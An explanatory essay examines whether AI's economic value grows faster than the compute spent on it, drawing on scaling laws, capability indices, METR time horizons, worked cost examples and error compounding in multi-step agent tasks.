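# Whether the economic value of AI is convex in capability despite logarithmic returns to compute

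## The claim and the scaling results behind it

Developers make artificial intelligence (AI) models better largely by using more computing power, and each further improvement has tended to need a multiple of the power that went into the last. Spending on AI has kept multiplying, although in most industries this pattern would be a reason for investment to tail off. Those who spend mostly justify it on the expectation that a somewhat better model will be worth a great deal more money. A curve is convex where each further unit of input adds more than the one before, and concave where each adds less. The usual technical measures of AI quality are concave in computing power, and the dispute is over whether economic value is nevertheless convex.

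Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. During training, a developer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model. Language models go through two main kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task without being instructed at each step. For example, it might find a bug in a program, change the code and test the change.

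### Altman's three observations

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, summarized the argument in a short essay called *Three Observations* in February 2025. His first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. If going from 1 unit of compute to 10 raises intelligence by one step, the next step takes 100 units and the one after that 1,000. His second is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He reports that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His third is that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that each step of intelligence multiplies value by a larger factor than the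 step before, rather than by the same factor as in exponential growth.

From this Altman infers that exponentially increasing investment has no reason to stop in the near future. The inference is valid if one grants the premises. Investment that grows exponentially buys intelligence in equal steps, each step multiplies value by more than the last one did, and so value sooner or later outruns spending, however fast the spending grows. (Merely exponential value would not guarantee this, since the answer would then turn on which of two rates was larger.)

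He offers no derivation or data for the third observation, and no unit in which intelligence could increase linearly. His closest support is the example of a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, with a lot of supervision. He then suggests imagining 1,000 of them, or a million. But this example is mostly about quantity. A thousand copies need about a thousand times the inference compute of one, and their number has no bearing on whether a slightly cleverer agent would be worth disproportionately more. If anything in the example produces convexity, it is an unstated threshold at which one copy becomes good enough to employ.

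AI's value to society can also exceed the revenue of the companies that train the models. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that hardly anyone now thinks about transistor companies. If AI's gains spread the same way, its value to society could soar while the companies that train the models collect too little of it to pay for the next one. His observation about prices also applies to a fixed level of performance, which quickly gets cheaper, while the best available level may not. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has only been possible with more costly models.

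### How much compute an improvement takes

The cost side of the argument rests on scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. Performance is usually measured by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one half.

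The philosopher Toby Ord looked hard at these laws in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, and found them much less flattering than their reputation. His main exhibit is the 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers reported that loss falls as a power of compute. With L for loss, C for compute and k for a constant, the relationship is

L = k × C^(−0.05)

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2 to the 20th power), and one of the paper's graphs shows loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Ord defines accuracy as 1/L, the inverse of the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. The data required grows as the 11th power, and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) as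 the 13th. He adds that the 2022 "Chinchilla" study found a curve slightly worse than a power law. Some departure of this kind is to be expected, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce its loss to zero.

A power law differs slightly from a logarithm, because each tenfold increase in compute removes 11 per cent of the remaining loss rather than the same absolute amount every time. With such a small exponent, the two are hard to tell apart over the range of compute that a developer crosses in a few years, and other measures do look logarithmic. OpenAI's chart for o1, a 2024 model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, shows accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, whether that compute is used in training or in answering. Ord makes the same point with the GPT series. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21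 calculations to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, or roughly 70 times more at each generation. People noticed the improvement each time, but Ord remarks that one would hope for a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources.

So Ord and Altman agree about the costs. Ord also allows that Altman's conclusion may be right. He writes that it is "entirely possible" that financial returns rise very quickly as technical quality rises. If they grow more than in proportion to resources, that would explain an industry of a few companies each investing as much as it can. Profits from each system could then finance the next, until power supply, chip production or data ran short. He also notes that AI might eventually replace more than half of all human labour, which could justify investing heavily for small technical gains along the way. Ord does not try to estimate these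 possibilities. His numbers do rule out the common inference that scaling must be profitable because the scaling laws are smooth. The laws describe "poor but predictable" returns in loss, not in anything that customers buy.

The choice of measure matters more here than either essay suggests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. To estimate a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that those skills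 are becoming harder to measure.

For the same models, returns to compute can look much better when measured by time horizon instead of loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observe that time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. Within two families of open models, they also find that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On that evidence, multiplying compute by a given factor multiplies task length by a roughly constant factor, so the return is not logarithmic.

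Task length in hours is also an uneven measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Capability has no natural unit, so a claim that returns are logarithmic or convex means little unless it specifies what is on the vertical axis.

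### Algorithms move the curve

Besides adding compute, researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, which reduce the compute needed for a given result. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given loss has fallen about threefold a year. A common measure of such gains is "effective compute", the compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. Ord multiplies the threefold gain by a fourfold annual rise in actual compute to get about a twelvefold rise in effective compute each year.

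He objects that a gain of this kind changes the constant but not the exponent. Replacing C with 3C in the formula lowers loss by about 5 per cent, once, and the next tenfold increase in compute still lowers it by 11 per cent. Every point on the curve now takes a third of the compute it did, but the curve is as flat as before. This may not always hold. Ord thinks a different way of learning might scale far better, and he cites the human mind, which learns without an internet's worth of text, as evidence that one exists.

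In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate how much of the gains came from better data and how much from better models. They trained small models on every combination of yearly public training recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, which is slightly less than a doubling each year and well short of threefold. But the experiment was tiny by industry standards, and Patel and Han suspect that it understates the value of work on models, which mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. If so, algorithmic progress has mattered more because it let developers keep scaling up compute, despite the diminishing returns, than because it reduced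 the compute needed for a given score.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's own record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist released in November 2026, complicates this picture. Developers rarely share such records. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls this loss log-perplexity and argues that progress in training better predictors is the key to understanding advances in AI. According to the summary of his figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the right token. If loss measures capability, the figures strongly support Altman's third observation, although the mathematical results were also partly due to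 training whose effects loss does not measure.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the series for METR. It covers 13 models, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

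Steady growth in compute along an unchanged power law cannot produce such a bend. If compute grows at a constant rate, loss falls by a constant percentage each year, which is a smaller absolute amount each time. As a rough illustration, a fall of 0.156 from a starting point of 0.9 would need about 45 times more effective compute in a year under Ord's exponent of 0.05, which comes from different data and may not fit OpenAI's code. That is several times the twelvefold annual rise he worked with. The faster fall could come from a burst of spending, better algorithms, better data or a steeper curve, and the published chart does not distinguish between them because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot against training compute. Without that plot, the acceleration is evidence that progress over time has sped up, but it gives little reason to revise Ord's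 estimate of the returns to compute alone.

One fairly mundane explanation, proposed by the LessWrong user gw in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had spare compute to grow into. The flat stretch before the bend fits this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A comparison with Anthropic also fits. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, the loss of Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less distinct, partly because their loss had never stopped falling. A catch-up like this would not happen every year.

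Ord suspects a measurement artefact, because newer models are trained more heavily on code and OpenAI measured loss on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download, and his results barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead. This gives some reason to doubt Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's series, because the 19 models came from other companies.

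A deeper difficulty is that loss and capability have each improved without a matching improvement in the other. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presents Anthropic's curve, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage at all. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 loss fell sharply, but according to Techkoll neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, so scores can rise with little change in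 loss. Ivanov estimates that among his open models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open models improved overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent.

### From compute to money

An exponent for loss therefore answers only a small part of the question, because compute leads to economic value through four steps. First, compute has to improve capability, on some measure relevant to work. Second, capability has to improve reliability, and an agent that performs each action a little better may or may not finish a long task noticeably more often. Third, reliability has to lead to automation, which depends on when a business will hand over a task and whether it must keep paying someone to check the result. Fourth, automation has to produce economic value, both for the economy, where the tasks machines cannot do may limit the gains from automating the others,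 and for the company that paid for the compute. Returns can be convex or concave at any step, and a steep rise at one can disappear at the next. Altman's third observation is a claim about the combined effect of the last three steps.

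## When value can grow faster than compute

If each equal step in capability takes a fixed multiple of the compute used for the last one, value can still be convex in compute, but only if it rises fast enough with capability. Basic calculus gives the exact rate required.

Let x be compute and c be capability, on some scale where c = a ln x. The constant a is the capability gained whenever compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.72. Let V(c) be the value of a model with capability c. A convex curve has a positive second derivative. The slope of value with respect to compute is

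dV/dx = a V′(c) / x

The x underneath drags this slope down, because a unit of compute adds less capability the more compute there already is. Differentiating again gives

d²V/dx² = (a / x²) × (a V″(c) − V′(c))

As long as more capability is worth more, so that V′ is positive, value is convex in compute only where

V″(c) / V′(c) > 1/a

Convexity in capability requires only that V″ be positive, a much weaker condition than the one for convexity in compute, which is that V″/V′ exceed 1/a. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of capability, so that a is about 0.43, and that value is the cube of capability. Successive units of capability then bring value to 1, 8, 27 and 64, so value is convex in capability. But V″/V′ is 2/c, which falls below 1/a once c passes about 0.87. Value therefore becomes concave in compute before the first tenfold increase is complete, and it stays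 concave.

Exponential value is the borderline case. If V = e^(bc), where c is capability, then V″/V′ equals b everywhere. Substituting c = a ln x, where x is compute, gives V = x^(ab). Doubling compute therefore more than doubles value when ab is above 1 and less than doubles it when ab is below 1.

If, as before, tenfold compute adds one unit of capability, and each unit multiplies value by 5, then value grows as compute raised to the power 0.70, the base-10 logarithm of 5. A thousand times the compute brings 125 times the value, so value per unit of compute falls by a factor of eight. If each unit multiplies value by 20 instead, the exponent is 1.30, and a thousand times the compute brings 8,000 times the value. The break-even multiplier is 10, so value can grow exponentially with capability and still grow more slowly than compute, as it does at a multiplier of 5.

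Altman's claim that value is super-exponential means that the multiplier itself keeps rising. Even a rising multiplier doesn't guarantee that value is convex in compute. For example, value never becomes convex if the multiplier climbs from 3 to 5 to 6 and levels off toward 8.

### A measured case

Epoch AI publishes an index that comes close to this idealised curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for general capability, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

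score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability moves the score a lot. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores, of which the paper had 1,324, from 179 models.

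The fit doesn't use compute data, so Ho and colleagues could compare its results with compute afterwards. They did this within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They fitted C = k ln(compute) + b and found an average k of 0.168, with a range of 0.12 to 0.20. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the paper's scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At the average k, closing that gap through compute alone would take roughly 500 times as much compute.

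They also compared capability with METR's 50 per cent time horizons and found that the horizon grows exponentially with capability, as exp(3.69C − 4.58). Combining the two fits makes the horizon proportional to compute raised to the power 0.62 (3.69 × 0.168), so it is concave in compute even though it is exponential in measured capability. Ten times the compute lengthens the horizon about 4.2-fold. If a model's value were proportional to its horizon, value would also be concave in compute. For value to be convex in compute, each doubling of the horizon would have to roughly triple value.

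The exponent of 0.62 is shaky. Estimates from the three Llama families range from 0.44 to 0.74, and each family has only four models, all of which predate reasoning models. Fitting every model with known compute at once raises k to 0.22 and the exponent to about 0.81, which is still below 1. Ho and colleagues expect that method to overstate k, because models with more compute also tended to have better algorithms.

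Better algorithms raise b in the formula. By the paper's central estimate, they cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold. That adds about 0.30 units of capability a year, and the fourfold annual growth in compute that Ord cites would add about 0.23. Together they come close to the best models' actual improvement of 0.55 units a year. On these figures, using more compute accounts for less than half of the improvement, so a graph of capability or value over time makes the returns to compute look higher than they are. Like the algorithmic gains that Ord describes, a higher b does not change the exponent. New methods might also raise k, which would change it, but Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test that.

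### Whether the next dollar pays

People arguing about AI spending often conflate three questions: whether value is convex in capability, whether it is convex in compute, and whether the next dollar spent on compute returns more than a dollar. The cubic example shows that the first two are different. The third is also separate, because it depends on the slope of the value curve, not its curvature.

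In the earlier case, ten times the compute multiplies value by 5. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 million and a model trained with one unit is worth $10 million. At one unit, extra compute adds value at a rate of about $7 million a unit. The rate falls to about $1.75 million at 100 units, still well above the price, and reaches $1 million at about 640 units. It therefore makes sense for a developer to scale up 640-fold, even though returns diminish throughout. At 1,000 units, the model would be worth $1.25 billion and cost $1 billion. The developer would still make a profit overall, but the last 360 units would have cost more than the value they added.

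Ord's Forethought essay explains the early enthusiasm for scaling in much this way. He argues that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, saw that a training run could be thousands of times larger than any previous machine-learning experiment and still be affordable for a large company and worth the money, given the possible benefits. That reasoning depends on a high starting value and a lot of room to scale, and it holds even with diminishing returns.

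When the price of compute falls, a developer can profitably buy more of it, and in the example its total spending rises too, even without any convexity. The value of an extra unit of compute halves with each tenfold increase in compute. If the price also halves, the developer stops at 6,400 units instead of 640 and spends five times as much.

Falling compute prices can also make diminishing returns look like increasing ones. Suppose value grows as compute to the power 0.70, and a company doubles its budget in a year when the price of compute halves. It now has four times the compute, and value rises about 2.6-fold, faster than spending. A plot of value against spending for the two years would give an exponent of about 1.4, although the exponent at either year's prices is 0.70. Better algorithms distort the plot in the same direction. Revenue that outgrows spending for years therefore doesn't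 show that a larger budget in any one of those years would have raised revenue more than proportionally.

Value can also be convex in compute while early spending loses money. Suppose ten times the compute multiplies value by 20, and the first unit of compute, again costing $1 million, produces a model worth only $100,000. Each extra dollar of compute then adds less than a dollar of value until about 880 units, and the model is worth less than its total cost until about 2,100. A developer that runs out of money, chips or electricity before then makes a loss. A developer that gets past that point has no reason to stop scaling until something outside the formula intervenes, such as the size of the market. Early losses are compatible with either curve, which is one reason the argument is hard to settle from company accounts.

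### Whether capability has a scale at all

The argument so far depends on a scale on which capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available scale can support this kind of argument. Claims about acceleration or curvature need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 1 to 2 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 2 to 3. An ordinal scale only ranks things. Lewis thinks that measures of AI capability are good enough to rank models but not for much more.

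Lewis describes two links, one between a test result and the trait it tests, and one between that trait and the thing people care about. A ranking can carry over even when both links are loose, but the sizes of the differences carry over only if both are nearly exact. They are nearly exact for a sprinter, whose time over 100 metres shows how fast he runs, but far from exact for a footballer. Lewis points out that Zidane did not run ten times faster than a typical professional or kick the ball ten times harder, though the best players can be ahead by orders of magnitude in championships or lifetime earnings.

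Benchmark scores aren't proportional to capability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50 per cent better at maths than someone who gets 4, a score of zero seldom means complete inability, and 100 per cent seldom means mastery. The value of an extra point also depends on the use. For an autopilot, perhaps only the last fraction of a per cent matters, and all lower scores are equally useless. For scientific breakthroughs, any success at all might be transformative, and a higher success rate would be a bonus.

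The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more serious attempt. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. The published version uses different units from the paper and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis objects that the intervals come from the choice of a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve makes a rise from 27 to 50 per cent worth one unit of capability and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent worth two. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent fitted the scores equally well but spaced the models differently.

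Lewis concedes that replacing one curve with another would hardly change the broad picture. He is more doubtful of the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them. Test designers also keep producing benchmarks that separate current models, so the measure of capability changes along with the models.

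This matters for the speed-up that came with reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have advanced by 14 index points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Lewis notes that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and that many of them test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models excel at. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from testing reasoning models on reasoning. Lewis rightly calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up and the fit had correctly allowed for the steeper benchmarks.

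Epoch's appeal to impressiveness has another problem. In a version of the index that Ho and colleagues extended to older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that sparse early data may explain the mismatch, or the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Lewis suggests that the intervals never tracked impressiveness. Using a single axis is also a choice. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 refit, splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an axis for older question-and-answer tests.

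### Time horizons and the case of Claude Opus

Time horizons look more promising, because minutes have a true zero and one horizon can meaningfully be twice as long as another. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Lewis observes that this is essentially the formula behind Epoch's index, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. Since METR gives every model the whole set of tasks, a model's total score nearly determines its horizon. Lewis finds that about 6 percentage points of raw score correspond to one doubling. A rise from 40 to 70 per cent of tasks solved therefore corresponds to five doublings, which make the horizon 32 times as long.

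Lewis acknowledges that this is more than a relabelling, because METR measured how long the tasks take people independently of how models score on them. He attributes the exponential to people, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's ability. Studies of human test-taking fit this pattern. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks from maintaining its code, but few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times more capable in general. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to ordinary ideas of ability, and taking it turns the exponential rise in horizons into a roughly straight line.

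Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50 per cent time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase added more capability than the whole history of computing up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend, estimates at that length are very uncertain, and on the 80 per cent horizon the increase is only 40 per cent as large as all the progress before it. But in any steady exponential, the latest doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

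On Epoch AI's index, the same update is a gain of 5 points, from 150 to 155, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. This is roughly consistent with METR's result. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, and the rise from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings. But a doubling adds about the same number of points to the index each time, while each doubling of the horizon adds more minutes than the last.

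### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale can therefore turn a convex curve into a concave one, even when every model stays in the same order. The made-up figures below show this for four models. Each model has ten times the compute and four times the time horizon of the one before, and scores one point higher on a capability index. These steps are close to what the fits by Ho and colleagues imply.

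| Model | Compute | Index | Time horizon | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 hour | $1 million |
| B | 10 | 1 | 4 hours | $3 million |
| C | 100 | 2 | 16 hours | $9 million |
| D | 1,000 | 3 | 64 hours | $27 million |

Value is convex in the index, because the three steps add $2 million, $6 million and $18 million. But for the same models and customers, value is concave in time horizon, because each extra hour adds about $670,000 between A and B, $500,000 between B and C, and $375,000 between C and D. Using value itself as the measure of capability would make the curve a straight line.

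Two people who measure capability on different scales can look at the same sales figures and disagree about whether value is convex in capability, with neither of them wrong. The columns for compute and value are the same on any capability scale, or with none at all: the value added by each extra unit of compute falls from about $220,000 to $67,000 to $20,000. A new scale changes both V(c) and c(x), but the changes cancel when the two functions are combined. The same is true if dollars of spending replace compute.

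This gives Altman's claim a definite meaning that it otherwise lacks. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, as his first observation suggests, then super-exponential value means that each tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by more than the last one did. That could be checked against data, because it concerns quantities that have units. The check would be awkward, since it would require holding algorithms fixed and deciding whether to count only training compute or also the compute used for experiments and for running the model.

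Capability scales are still useful. Lewis accepts that some may suit particular purposes better than others, and compares the current state of AI measurement to early thermometry, when mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed and nobody yet had a theory to tell which was right. For forecasting, a good scale is one on which past progress makes a straight line. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* puts more trust in measures that directly estimate a real-world quantity than in scores from a mix of tasks. If an agent becomes worth employing at some level of ability, the same models pass that threshold on every scale that ranks them in the same order, though the choice of scale affects whether the threshold looks abrupt or gradual on a chart.

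Another reason to use time horizon when studying economic value is that employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis grants that an agent able to do tasks twice as long might, very roughly, be twice as productive, but he doubts that the two are closely linked, even in software. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20 per cent slowdown to a 20 per cent speed-up, with many caveats. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's day's work, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs and need less background knowledge.

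Lewis considers money the least bad measure of capability. The amount customers will pay for an upgraded model shows how much the upgrade is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the model is. Economic figures also have an obvious meaning. People clearly should care if unemployment doubles, while it is an open question whether they should care about an index score of 300. The case for using money is stronger than Lewis makes it when the dispute is over convexity, because that dispute is about economic value itself and money no longer has to stand in for capability.

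Money is also a distorted measure of value. Lewis lists subsidised demand, circular financing (in which AI companies and their suppliers fund each other's purchases) and markets where the winner takes nearly everything. In a winner-take-all market, a slightly better model can bring its developer far more revenue by taking customers from a rival, while society gains only the slight improvement. The leading company's revenue would then be steeply convex in capability, while the value to everyone else would be nearly flat. Revenue trends are also no safer to extend than other trends. A reader who replied to the essay agreed that revenue is a good number to watch, but noted that if its current trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

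Lewis also recognises that economic figures come late. Revenue reflects how much customers valued existing models, built with compute that developers have already paid for. If value rises sharply once models reach some higher level of reliability, sales of less reliable models may not show it in advance.

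## How small gains in accuracy lengthen the tasks an agent can finish

The exponents so far come from fits to test scores, and they don't explain why value should rise steeply with capability. One proposed reason is that useful work takes many steps. An agent that repairs a program or books a trip may have to get a hundred actions right in a row, so a small improvement in its accuracy on each action can let it get much further. If customers pay for finished tasks, tests of short questions would understate progress.

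Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that an agent carries out one step correctly. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that success at one step has no bearing on success at the next, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through t steps with probability p^t. To find the length H at which the success rate has fallen to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

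H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table gives this length to the nearest step.

| Step accuracy | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising accuracy per step from 90 to 95 per cent adds 7 steps to the length of task an agent can finish half the time, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one point, adds 624. When errors are rare, ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step, is close to minus the error rate, so this length is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length, even when the improvement is from 0.10 to 0.05 per cent and would be too small to detect on most benchmarks. Requiring a higher success rate reduces the length by the same factor at every level of accuracy. At 99.9 per cent step accuracy,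 an agent can complete tasks of only about 10 steps with 99 per cent success.

### The same formula as an argument for doom

Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, used this formula in 2023 to argue that language models could not be made reliable. In his posts, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, e is the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He writes that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. LeCun (2024) adds in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, that the problem is not fixable "without a major redesign".

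LeCun argues that, at a fixed error rate, the chance of success falls towards zero as the output gets longer. The same algebra supports the optimists, who point out that the length a model can complete at a given success rate grows without limit as errors become rarer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Under those assumptions, a model with a 1 per cent error rate per token has an even chance of going wrong within about 70 tokens, and one with a 0.1 per cent rate within about 700. Models regularly write good answers much longer than that, so either errors that ruin an answer are very rare or models recover from many of their errors.

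The result is very different if an agent can recover from errors. Suppose that at each step it has a 1 per cent chance of going off track and, once off, a 10 per cent chance of getting back on. Its chance of being on track levels off at about 91 per cent, however long the task. Miranda suggests testing whether a model with recovery fits real systems better, especially those that use a checker to reject bad steps.

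Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are irreversible. The length of task an agent can finish depends on how often it makes a mistake that nobody corrects in time. An agent that makes a mistake on 2 per cent of steps and corrects half of those mistakes has an effective error rate of 1 per cent, which gives it an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If it corrected 95 per cent of its mistakes, that length would rise to about 693 steps, although its accuracy on a test of single steps would be the same.

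### A test with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, makes the optimistic argument and tests how models cope with long tasks. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, the researchers give a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, and then send it one word per turn. The model has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires.

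The models tested were Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion, none of which were allowed to write out any reasoning first. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99 per cent would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

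Models remained almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. An estimate of step accuracy based on isolated questions would therefore have been much too high for the full task.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. An update counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later updates wrong. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations, the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they rewrote the model's past answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with a fully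 correct history, so length alone reduced it somewhat. It fell further as they put in more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones.

Larger models handled long conversations better, but they did not handle their own earlier mistakes any better. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. One possible reason is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of wrong sums most likely continues with another wrong sum.

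However, self-conditioning can't explain the collapse within 15 turns, because Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed after its first mistake, and that mistake can't be a reaction to earlier ones. Self-conditioning matters more in ordinary work, where a single mistake is often repairable, because it makes the agent less reliable when it needs to recover. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that something similar was involved in roughly 20, 33 and 48 per cent of them, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

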